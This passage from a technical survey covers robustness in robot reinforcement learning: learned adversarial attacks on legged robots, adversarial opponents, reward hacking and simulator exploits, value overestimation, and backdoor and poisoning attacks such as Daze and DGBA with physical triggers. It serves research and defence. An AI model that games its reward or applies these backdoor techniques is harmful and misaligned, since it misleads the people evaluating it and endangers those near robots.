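The researchers then trained the stronger policy further, with a 5% chance of meeting the attacker instead of random disturbances. A new attacker failed to topple the retrained policy, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also withstood the new attack while an operator applied extra disturbances. It kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original policy quickly lost it. In normal walking, the average speed error on four kinds of terrain changed by less than 0.01 m/s.

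Retraining protects only against disturbances like those the attacker finds. In an experiment with the simpler policy, the first attacker could push the robot towards only one side. After retraining, a new attacker that could push both ways toppled the robot by pushing in the direction the first attacker could not.

Domain randomisation gave only partial protection against learned attacks. A policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons, changing five times a second, still fell under a learned attack with the same force limit. It withstood stronger pushes than a policy trained without random pushes, and retraining it on the learned attack let it withstand even stronger ones.

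### Humanoids in 2025 and 2026

Learned disturbances are also far more damaging than random ones for two-legged robots. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Their attacker can change sensor readings, the terrain map, the policy's actions and the strength of the motors. At each step it decides whether to attack at all, and every attack costs it some reward. Random and learned disturbances had the same limits in these simulated tests:

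| How the policy was trained | Success under random disturbances | Success under learned attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0% |
| Learned attacker | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Domain randomisation raised success under random disturbances by 17 percentage points but made no difference under the learned attack. The attacker did not disturb the robot on flat ground, but disturbed it briefly as it was about to climb stairs. Attacking at every step was worse for training, because the policy became cautious all the time and performed worse when undisturbed.

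Retraining also improved the real robot's walking without an attacker. In 20 attempts per terrain, success rose from 45% with domain randomisation to 85% with retraining on stairs, from 55% to 90% on slopes, and from 80% to 95% on grass, where the difference was only three attempts. This is the most useful addition to the ANYmal results because robots are far more likely to have to climb stairs than to face a deliberate attacker.

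An attacker that keeps adapting is harder to resist. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), software agents repeatedly revised attacks on a simulated humanoid and defences against them. The robot reached its goal in 10 of 40 attacked runs without a defence and in 25 of 120 with one, a slightly lower rate. With a defence, it succeeded in 11 of the 90 runs in which the attack alone would have stopped it, but in only 14 of the 30 in which the attack alone was harmless. Adding a defence can therefore apparently worsen the outcome of an attack. One defence rejected large tilt readings, but false readings still caused falls. A later attack kept its false rotation readings below the defence's threshold.

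### Weak joints: Ant and Humanoid

Motors can also be slightly stronger or weaker than the policy expects. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, multiplied each joint's torque by a constant factor:

a′ᵢ = (1 + δᵢ)·aᵢ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here aᵢ is the torque the policy requests at joint i. The factors stay the same throughout an episode, as they would with a modelling error or a worn motor. To find the worst factors, the researchers compared random search, gradient descent and differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates and combines their differences. The search needed only the rewards from simulated walks, averaged over 100 walks for each candidate.

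The four-legged Ant, with eight joints, lost much of its reward once the torques could change by 30% or more. The most damaging combination of changes strongly altered the torques on three legs and barely altered those on the fourth, which unbalanced the gait. The two-legged Humanoid, with 17 joints, kept its reward even at 50%.

Otomo and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference. The Humanoid's controller may have learned to avoid falling because the robot fell often during training, or the robot's body may make its torques affect walking less because fewer feet touch the ground. Both policies were trained with PPO, so the training algorithm can't explain the difference.

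However, the Humanoid receives a constant reward of 5 points per step and the Ant only 1. The larger constant could encourage a safer gait in the Humanoid and could also hide some loss of speed in its score.

The search method is another possible cause. Differential evolution clearly beat random search on the Ant but not on the Humanoid, where it had to search 17 dimensions instead of eight. It may have missed a harmful combination, although random search and gradient descent found none either. Constant factors are also a limited kind of attack, and the G1 results show that humanoid policies can fail completely when an attacker chooses when to act. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, so it is weak evidence that two-legged robots are sturdier.

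### Training against changed actions

Action-robust reinforcement learning gives an adversary partial control of the robot during training. In two earlier versions by Tessler and colleagues, the adversary proposes an action b alongside the policy's action a. In one, the robot carries out b instead of a with a fixed probability α. In the other, it always carries out the mixture (1 − α)·a + α·b. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the adversary add a change δ to the policy's action, with each component of δ limited to a size of ε. The policy is trained to maximize its return under the worst such adversary.

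A smoothness penalty doesn't help here, because the change bypasses the policy network. Like WocaR, Nie and colleagues' method learns a worst-case critic instead of training a separate attacker, but the minimum is over changes to the action. For a deterministic policy π, the critic satisfies

Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[min over δ of Q_adv(s′, π(s′) + δ)]

OA-TD3, a version of TD3, optimizes a weighted mixture of the ordinary value and this worst-case value. When the gradients of the two objectives conflict, it removes the conflicting part of each.

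The table gives average returns without disturbances, then under the strongest of four attacks. That attack uses a worst-case critic trained separately for each policy. The column for Tessler's methods shows the better of the two versions in each test.

| Robot | TD3 | TD3, random action noise | Tessler's methods | OA-TD3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
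| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

OA-TD3 scores best in every case, and it also scores higher than TD3 when undisturbed. Tessler's methods made the Ant and HalfCheetah so cautious or clumsy that they scored far below ordinary TD3 even under attack.

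Under the strongest attack, however, OA-TD3 still loses more than half its score on the Ant and about three quarters on the other robots. Its lead over TD3 on HalfCheetah is smaller than the standard error of either score. The gains are clearer against a weaker attack that uses an ordinary critic, where Hopper's score rose from 1,110 to 2,554 and Walker2d's from 1,938 to 4,006. Nie and colleagues also applied the method to PPO, which raised Hopper's score under the strongest attack from 1,473 to 2,575. None of the four attacks uses a separately trained attacker like the one that toppled ANYmal, so the true worst-case scores could be lower.

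### Opponents that win by lying down

An attacker can defeat a robot's policy without access to the robot's sensors, motors or body. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave and colleagues used simulated contests between two robots. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps by self-play, practising against earlier versions of their opponents. The researchers froze each victim's policy and used PPO to train a new opponent against it for 20 million steps.

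In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. An adversarial blocker stopped it in 86%. This blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker. It did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78%. The adversary therefore wins by influencing what the runner observes, even though the observations are accurate.

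Unfamiliar behaviour alone rarely defeats a trained controller. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so the adversary had to find particular unfamiliar positions. In a sumo game, where falling means losing, an adversary knelt in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of matches, fewer than normal opponents won.

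The same attack was much less effective when both wrestlers had Ant bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that observation size matters, since the opponent's joint positions take up 15 numbers for the Ant and 24 for the Humanoid. The Ant is more robust than the Humanoid here but less robust in the torque experiment, so neither body is safer in general.

Even an opponent with a simple body can defeat a trained policy. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a simple world in which a robot could observe everything. Five PPO robots had trained alongside a simulated person who moved at random, so they had never dealt with anyone who stood in the way on purpose. Another policy, trained to control the person and reduce the robot's reward, learned to loiter near a corner, which made the robot freeze.

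### Whether retraining stops new opponents

When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the adversarial blocker, that blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new blocker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had, but by a different method, lying in the runner's path and tripping it. Retraining had apparently removed much of the confusion, but the runner was still vulnerable to physical contact. Retraining only against the adversary also left the runner unable to beat the normal blocker, and retraining against both raised the normal blocker's win rate from 48% to 57%.

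Training against more varied opponents makes policies somewhat harder to exploit. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained victim policies against many opponents at once in two simple games. In Laser Tag, where players on a grid try to hit each other with a beam, an attacker needed on average less than 60% of the victim's training time to beat a victim trained by self-play. Successful attacks took longer to find when the victim had trained against 20 to 80 opponents, but training against 80 opponents takes 81 times as many steps in total. In the other game, using more than two opponents brought no significant further gain.

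Another defence, PATROL, retrains the victim against an attacker. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found it effective with one victim and one attacker whose interests were directly opposed. That test also assumed the defender already knew the attacker's agent.

The most thorough test of repeated retraining comes from the board game Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) started with a superhuman program and spent nine rounds alternately training attackers and retraining the program to resist them. The final program usually beat the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final program, still won 81% of games against it at one search setting.

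These results look worse than those for ANYmal and the G1, where retraining held up well. One likely reason is that the attackers in the walking experiments had to stay within small limits, such as 3° of orientation error, while an opponent can choose any movement its body allows. Czempin and Gleave similarly suggest that two-player games offer more varied attacks than limited changes to a robot's dynamics. A retrained walking policy may therefore be reliable against the pushes it practised on but still be vulnerable to another robot.

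### Model-based controllers

Learned attacks can also make robots fall when their controllers aren't neural networks. Shi and colleagues attacked a model-predictive controller on a simulated Unitree A1, another four-legged robot. They allowed the attack the same false commands and orientation errors as against the stronger ANYmal policy, and the robot fell. Because the two robots differ, the result doesn't show which kind of controller is more robust.

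Akki and Chen (2025), in *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control*, ran model predictive and reinforcement-learning controllers on the same simulated Unitree Go1 with the same task, so differences between robot bodies could not affect the comparison. They measured the largest push each controller could withstand in each direction. A larger push limit would not show which controller better resists a learned attacker, because ANYmal's simple policy passed all its standard push tests and then fell every time under a learned attack sequence.

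## Reward flaws, simulator flaws and value errors in reinforcement learning

The attackers that toppled ANYmal and the G1 used reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in a policy. Ordinary training can also find weaknesses in the reward, the simulator or the critic's value estimates. If a behaviour scores better than it should, training makes it more frequent. Someone could plant such a flaw deliberately, but most are accidental.

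### Rewards for parts of a task

A reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise is hard to learn from, because a policy that starts with random movements may never finish. Engineers therefore often add shaping rewards, smaller rewards for partial progress. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) used them to teach a simulated arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. At each step, the arm received 0.125 for having its fingers close to the first brick, 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table, or 1 for having stacked it.

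While designing these rewards, the researchers ran into three unexpected failures. In the first, the arm flipped the brick because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point. Turning a brick over raises some points on it, so a height test at one of those points can reward a flip. In the second, the arm learned a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. In the third, the arm didn't stack the brick because the rewards for grasping would stop before the reward for stacking began.

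Holding on to the brick can be the best choice for a partly trained policy. Suppose 100 steps remain, rewards are not discounted, and holding the brick earns 25 while stacking it immediately earns 100. If a failed attempt earns nothing, trying to stack is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time, which is unlikely for a policy with little training at stacking.

Popov and colleagues solved the task by adding shaping rewards for bringing the brick closer to its destination. The same learning algorithm, a variant of DDPG, also learned to stack from the final reward alone when they started episodes at random points along a trained controller's successful runs. The earlier failures therefore came mainly from the rewards.

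Language models can now write reward code. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) describes two systems that do this. Text2Reward turns a task description into a Python function with a person's help, and Eureka refines its functions by evolutionary search. The paper argues that these functions tend to become very complex because each covers a whole task, and it proposes a simpler reward for each subtask. The brick experiments suggest a risk in this approach, since two of the three failures occurred in the transition from one subtask to the next.

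### Rewards from human and automated judges

Some tasks are easier to recognise than to describe in code. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a reward network to the answers with the formula

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

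where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the network gives to each clip. The policy learns to maximise the network's reward. If two clips look the same to the judge, the network has no reason to score them differently, even if the robot is holding the object in only one of them.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects but instead hovered between them and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp them. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, point out that the human judges had only one view of the scene. More judgements from the same camera would probably not have helped. OpenAI's researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the image, which made depth easier to judge.

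Vision-language models, which process images and text, can replace the human judge, but they also make mistakes. In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged. It gave another robot only 2 out of 5 for successfully opening a drawer. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a vision-language model's scores earned higher and higher predicted rewards on a nut-assembly task but never completed it.

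In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that is easier to miss than a success rate of zero. They further trained a policy to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images. The policy succeeded more often, but it also opened the wrong drawer more often. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success without increasing wrong-drawer openings. The table gives changes in simulation in percentage points, then results from 120 trials per row on a real Franka arm.

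| Reward for further training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | – | – | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The explanation starts from a common form of training that penalises a policy for moving away from its original behaviour π₀. The ideal result gives each possible run τ the probability

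π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β)

where r(τ) is the run's reward and a larger β means gentler training. Under gentle training, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is higher than the average over all the original policy's runs. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs together 0.32, because most attempts achieved little. Both successes and wrong-drawer runs therefore became more common, even though successes scored slightly higher.

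Engineers can run this check before training. It takes 120 to 512 runs of the original policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Luo and colleagues applied it in nine studies, and its predictions were correct in all of them. They made seven of those predictions before training. In a cube-stacking task, the check flagged one of three arrangements. After training, the share of runs that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

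A stricter pass mark is a simpler remedy. *VLAW* (2026) counts a run as successful only if the reward model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives in a sample of 40 runs. But a stricter pass mark is unreliable when the model confuses two objects. With a pass mark of 0.6, Robometer accepted 89% of wrong-drawer runs and only 73% of successful ones. Luo and colleagues instead re-rendered each simulated run with every object that the instruction did not name back in its starting position, and had Robometer score the new images. Runs that opened the wrong drawer then received little reward.

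### Simulators that create energy

Even a correct reward can lead to bad behaviour if the simulated physics is wrong. Physics engines move objects in steps of a few milliseconds and push them apart when they overlap. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced a flaw in this process in RoboTwin, a benchmark that runs on the PhysX engine. When a robot placed a can in a basket, the engine sometimes calculated an overlap of about 2 cm between the can and a thin wall, although the two were not touching. To remove a 21.5 mm overlap within one 4-millisecond step, the objects must separate at about 5.4 m/s.

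In one episode, a 10-gram can jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, gaining 2.4 joules, enough to lift it about 24 metres. A fixed threshold in the collision software caused the jump. With a smaller threshold, the LingBot-VA policy succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes instead of 89.

The flaw mostly hurt the policies, which had not trained to exploit it, but it sometimes helped them. LingBot-VA succeeded in 19 episodes that contained a false contact. When the researchers replayed the same actions with the engine separating the objects more slowly, 10 of the 19 failed. The same change made no difference in 133 episodes without a false contact. Reinforcement learning on this benchmark would therefore have rewarded some actions that worked only because of the flaw.

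Zhou and colleagues found that objects in another benchmark, RoboLab, stuck to an open gripper, so a policy trained there could learn to carry things without closing the gripper. Dharna and colleagues describe a related case from the game StarCraft II. Agents first exploited a reward for damaging shields that grow back, and after researchers fixed this, the agents learned to break the simulator.

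Domain randomisation may not remove a simulator flaw like this. In PhysX, the can flew out of the basket from 91% of 300 starting positions, and making the can ten times heavier only lowered this to 90%. In MuJoCo, a different physics engine, it flew out from 5%.

A real robot lacks the simulator's extra energy, so a policy that relies on it fails on hardware even if it did well in simulation. A policy can also fail on hardware without exploiting a simulator flaw. In *PGDG* (2026), a policy trained to imitate simulated examples often let real cardboard objects slip, which the researchers attributed to differences in friction and to the simulator treating cardboard as rigid. Engineers can check whether a policy exploits a flaw by replaying its simulated episodes with different contact settings or by testing it in a second physics engine.

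Researchers can also limit what the policy is rewarded for. *ConCent* (2026) adjusts the simulated contacts to reproduce one real demonstration, then rewards the policy for making the same sequence of contacts. Policies trained this way transferred to real robots more reliably than policies trained without the constraint. Planners that rely on a learned model can exploit its errors, much as policies exploit errors in a simulator.

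### Why Q-learning overestimates

Value estimates can be wrong even if the reward and the simulator are right. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Suppose that all m actions in the next state s′ have the same true value, and that each estimate has an independent random error with mean zero. The estimates are right on average, but the maximum selects whichever has the largest error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the probability that all of them are below x is Φ(x)^m, where Φ(x) is the probability for a single error. With φ as the normal density, the expected maximum is

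E[max error] = ∫ x · m · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

This is 0.56 for two actions and 1.54 for ten. With ten actions and γ = 0.99, the target is on average 1.52 too high.

The errors don't have to be independent for the maximum to be too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that if the errors across a state's m actions add up to zero and their mean square is C, the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions and C = 1, it is at least 0.33 too high.

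The error then spreads by bootstrapping, the use of one estimate to update another. An inflated value for one state raises the targets for the states that lead to it. If every state also adds new errors of the same kind, a bias B shared by all the estimates satisfies

B = γ · (B + 1.54)

With γ = 0.99, the bias B is about 152. If no reward exceeds 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the bias would be larger than any real return. Actual errors are not independent from state to state, so this calculation shows only how large the bias could become.

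In practice, overestimation varies between actions, so it can change which one ranks first, whereas a uniform bias would not. Bootstrapping then also spreads false information about which states are better. In tests on six Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN's value estimates were consistently higher than the returns its policies collected. In the two games with the most extreme overestimation, scores fell when the overestimation began.

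Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates, Q and Q′. One selects the action and the other evaluates it:

y = r + γ · Q′(s′, argmax over a′ of Q(s′, a′))

If the errors in Q and Q′ are independent, Q′ is no more likely to overrate the action that Q overrates most than any other action. The expected error in the ten-action example then falls from 1.54 to 0. In Double DQN, Q′ is an older copy of Q's network, so their errors are related, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy.

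Actor-critic methods have a similar bias because the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, including those it overrates. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, measured clear overestimation in DDPG on Hopper and Walker2d. An older copy of the critic helped little, because the policy changes so slowly that the two networks stay very similar. They therefore introduced TD3, which trains two critics and uses the lower estimate:

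y = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, π(s′)), Q₂(s′, π(s′)))

The minimum of the two critics' estimates can be too low. If their errors for a given action are independent with standard deviation 1, the lower estimate is on average 0.56 below the true value. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer this to overestimation because a policy tends to avoid underrated actions, so errors in their values spread less. PPO largely avoids the problem because its critic estimates the current policy's return without looking for the best action.

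### Learning from recorded data

A robot that continues to practise can correct an overestimate by trying the action and receiving less reward than predicted. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of recordings, which reduces wear on the robot but removes this correction. The training target still contains Q(s′, π(s′)), the estimated value of the action the policy would choose in the next state. If the recordings contain nothing like that action, the network must extrapolate its value, and training steers the policy towards actions whose values are overestimated.

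*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) demonstrated the problem by training DDPG on three sets of recordings from Hopper. The first came from a million steps of training with a lot of random exploration, and the second from a million steps by an expert policy. The third grew during training, as two policies learned from it simultaneously but only one controlled the robot.

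In all three tests, the offline policy did much worse than the policy that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The test with two simultaneous learners gives the clearest evidence about the cause, because both used the same algorithm and data but only one could observe the results of its own actions.

The researchers' remedy, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. One network proposes actions like those in the data, a second adjusts them slightly, and the critic picks the best. BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data in every task. Behaviour cloning did best on expert recordings, so those recordings were good enough to learn from, and DDPG's failure on them came from the algorithm rather than the data. When the recorded policy had acted at random 30% of the time, cloning did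 poorly, but BCQ did much better than that policy.

BCQ did not settle the matter. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when all the data came from a single policy, existing offline algorithms failed to outperform it. Many later methods are pessimistic, which means that they lower the value of poorly recorded actions instead of ruling them out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general form:

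Q̃(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

Here Q̂ is the ordinary estimate and Γ is a penalty that grows as the data gets sparser. The guarantee for this approach depends on how well the data covers what the best policy would do, so the data doesn't need to include every possible action.

Overestimation was still a research problem in 2026. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) attribute it, as BCQ's developers did, to untried actions that enter the value updates. They add a second policy that supplies actions with high but reliable value estimates, and report that this improves other offline methods on standard benchmarks. Other work tries to make pessimism more selective. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that CODAC, which predicts the whole range of possible returns, lowers all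 parts of that range uniformly.

Pessimism can also make a robot miss good actions. Suppose the recordings show an arm grasping a cup 100 times by the handle, with an estimated value of 0.80, and 4 times by the rim, with an estimated value of 0.95. If the penalty is 0.5/√n for an action recorded n times, the handle scores 0.75 and the rim 0.70, so the arm uses the handle. This is the better choice if the rim's true value is 0.60 but the worse one if it is 0.95, and four recordings are too few to tell which is the case. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with the usual strategy in online training, which raises the estimates of uncertain actions so that the robot tries them and collects the missing data.

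## Poisoned training and backdoors in reinforcement learning

An attacker can poison a policy by tampering with the data, rewards or simulator it learns from. Some attackers only want the robot to perform badly. Others plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, called the trigger, is present. A delivery robot with a backdoor could pass every test and then drive into a wall when it detects a particular sticker on the floor.

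### Why reinforcement learning is exposed

A reinforcement-learning policy collects its own data, so false rewards can change what data it collects. If they draw a robot towards one corner of a room, most of its later experience comes from that corner, and it has fewer chances to discover that other places are better. An image classifier normally learns from a fixed set of labelled pictures, so a false label changes the training target for only one picture.

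False rewards also affect earlier decisions. A false reward of c raises the estimated return k steps earlier by γᵏ·c. With γ = 0.99, a false reward of 10 adds about 6 points fifty steps earlier. The data from those earlier steps may be genuine, so checking it would not reveal the false reward.

A few steps also affect the policy much more than the rest. PPO weights each step by its advantage, the difference between the return that followed and the return the critic expected. Most steps turn out roughly as expected and barely change the policy, so an attacker can do a lot of damage by altering only the few surprising ones.

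### When false rewards are enough

An attacker who wants a robot to learn a particular bad policy can lower the reward whenever the robot deviates from that policy and leave all other rewards unchanged. As training goes on, the robot deviates less often, so the attacker has fewer rewards to change.

In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked out when reward poisoning is possible. They call a task attackable if the total size of the changes to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. Their proof covers linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of features that describe each state and action.

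A one-step task with a single feature shows why some tasks resist the attack. The reward is θ times the feature, with θ = 0.8. The attacker's preferred action has a feature value of 0.5 and earns 0.4, while a better action has a feature value of 1 and earns 0.8. If the attacker leaves the reward of 0.4 unchanged, a learner that fits θ to it estimates θ = 0.8 and still prefers the better action. If each action had its own feature, the attacker could make the better action look worse without changing the reward estimate for the preferred action.

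Vulnerability to reward poisoning therefore depends partly on the task and how the software represents it, as well as on the learning algorithm. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tested learned linear approximations of more complicated tasks, and poisoning was much harder where their theory predicted it would be. The proof does not cover the original tasks, which are usually not linear.

### What an attacker has to change

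Backdoor attacks are more selective than ordinary reward poisoning, because the policy must behave normally until the trigger appears. TrojDRL, published in 2019, adds a trigger to a small share of the robot's observations during training and gives extra reward when the robot responds with the target action a⁺. The extra reward c makes a⁺ the best choice if

Q(s, a⁺) + c > Q(s, a*)

where a* is the action that would normally be best. A fixed reward of 5 is enough if a⁺ costs the robot 3 points of later return, but not if it causes a crash that costs 100.

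Later attacks deal with this problem. In SleeperNets, the attacker waits until an episode has ended to set the false reward according to the return that followed. Q-Incept also estimates which actions led to high returns, then alters the training data so that a⁺ appears to have led to them. BadRL concentrates on the few states that influence the policy most.

All these attackers need access to the rewards. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, point out that SleeperNets and Q-Incept may even require malware that can alter the training computer's memory. Their own attack, Daze, needs only control of the simulator.

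| Attack | What the attacker must be able to alter | Why the policy learns the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Observations and rewards, sometimes actions | The target action earns extra reward |
| SleeperNets | Stored observations and rewards, after an episode | The false reward takes later returns into account |
| Q-Incept | Stored observations, actions and rewards | The target action appears to cause good results |
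| BadRL | Observations and rewards in a few states, sometimes actions | Those states have the most influence on training |
| Daze | Observations and transitions in the simulator | Other actions lead to a period of random movement |

### A backdoor without false rewards

Many robotics simulators, including MuJoCo and PyBullet, receive an action and return the next state. The user's code then calculates the reward, so a malicious simulator developer can neither see nor change it. Instead of manipulating the reward, the Daze attack relies on random actions being bad for almost any task.

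The simulator occasionally shows the robot a trigger. If the robot responds with the target action, the simulator ignores that action and lets the robot continue normally. If the robot does anything else, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones. The rewards remain correct, but they are lower after random movements, so the policy learns to take the target action when the trigger appears. On a real robot, nothing cancels the action, so it can cause a crash.

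Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in the altered simulator always takes the target action when the trigger appears. The simulator never imposes its random actions on such a policy, so the rest of the policy's training is the same as in an unaltered simulator and its normal behaviour is also optimal. The proof assumes that random actions are never part of an optimal policy, and practical training doesn't always find an optimal policy.

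In the experiments, the trigger appeared in 1% of the training steps for PPO policies on continuous-control tasks. An attack counted as successful if every component of the action, on a scale from −1 to 1, was within 0.2 of the target. The table gives averages over five training runs. All results come from simulation, including those for two custom robot tasks, Intersection and Waiter.

| Task | Success, Daze | Success, TrojDRL | Success, SleeperNets | Normal return, Daze | Normal return, unpoisoned |
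|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 | 441 |

Daze did best on every task except Intersection, where SleeperNets succeeded more often but reduced the normal return to 159, which would make the attack easier to notice. The comparison may be unfair to the older attacks, because their developers designed them for discrete actions and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them. On four Atari games, which have discrete actions, SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time, Q-Incept at least 99.2%, Daze at least 97.6% and TrojDRL at least 88.2%. Daze's main advantage on these games is that it needs less access.

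### From simulation to real robots

Rathbun and colleagues then copied two poisoned policies to real robots with depth cameras. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. In the Intersection task, a small wheeled TurtleBot2 normally waited for another robot to pass, but drove into it when the foam was in view. In the Waiter task, the trigger made a Fetch robot carrying a ball on a plate turn sharply left, hit a wall and drop the ball. These runs show that a backdoor can still work after a policy is moved from simulation to hardware, though the researchers give no success rate for the real robots.

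Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, measured success on a real robot, a TurtleBot3 that navigated with a camera and a laser scanner. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. Their attack, DGBA (diffusion-guided backdoor attack), was meant to make the robot turn, stop or drive straight ahead. They compared it with three older attacks, poisoning 5% of the training steps in each case. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot reached its goal without a trigger, then the share in which the trigger worked.

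| Training | PPO, goal reached | PPO, trigger worked | TRPO, goal reached | TRPO, trigger worked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

The older attacks became much less effective because a patch on the floor changes only part of what the robot observes. In a video game, the attacker can put the same pixels in the same corner of every frame, whereas the patch looks different to the robot as the distance, angle and lighting change, and the laser readings that accompany it also change. A policy may learn to respond to the patch only in combination with the laser readings from training, and fail to respond when those readings differ.

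DGBA uses a generative image model to produce many versions of the patch and trains the policy on them. The PPO success rate fell from 83.5% to 43.4% with a single fixed patch, to 56.7% without artificial changes in size, lighting and viewpoint, and to 51.6% when the attackers poisoned random steps instead of those with the largest advantages. The last result is direct evidence that a few steps matter more than the rest.

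However, DGBA also adds the attacker's objective to the policy's training updates, which requires control of the training program. The paper describes an attacker who can only alter some of the data. The results therefore show that a printed trigger can work reliably on a real robot, but not that someone who supplies only poisoned data could achieve the same success rate.

### Poisoned recordings

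Offline reinforcement learning lets an attacker poison a policy without access to the simulator or the training computer. BAFFLE, which *UBA-ORL* (2026) describes as the first such backdoor attack, puts a trigger into some recorded observations, replaces the actions recorded with them with bad ones, and gives those bad actions high rewards. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another attack that changes only the recorded rewards, so that bad behaviour looks better than good behaviour.

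Pessimism about unfamiliar actions offers little protection against these attacks, because a poisoned recording contains the bad action with a high reward. In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made their bad actions similar to those already in the data so that the algorithm would not treat them as unfamiliar.

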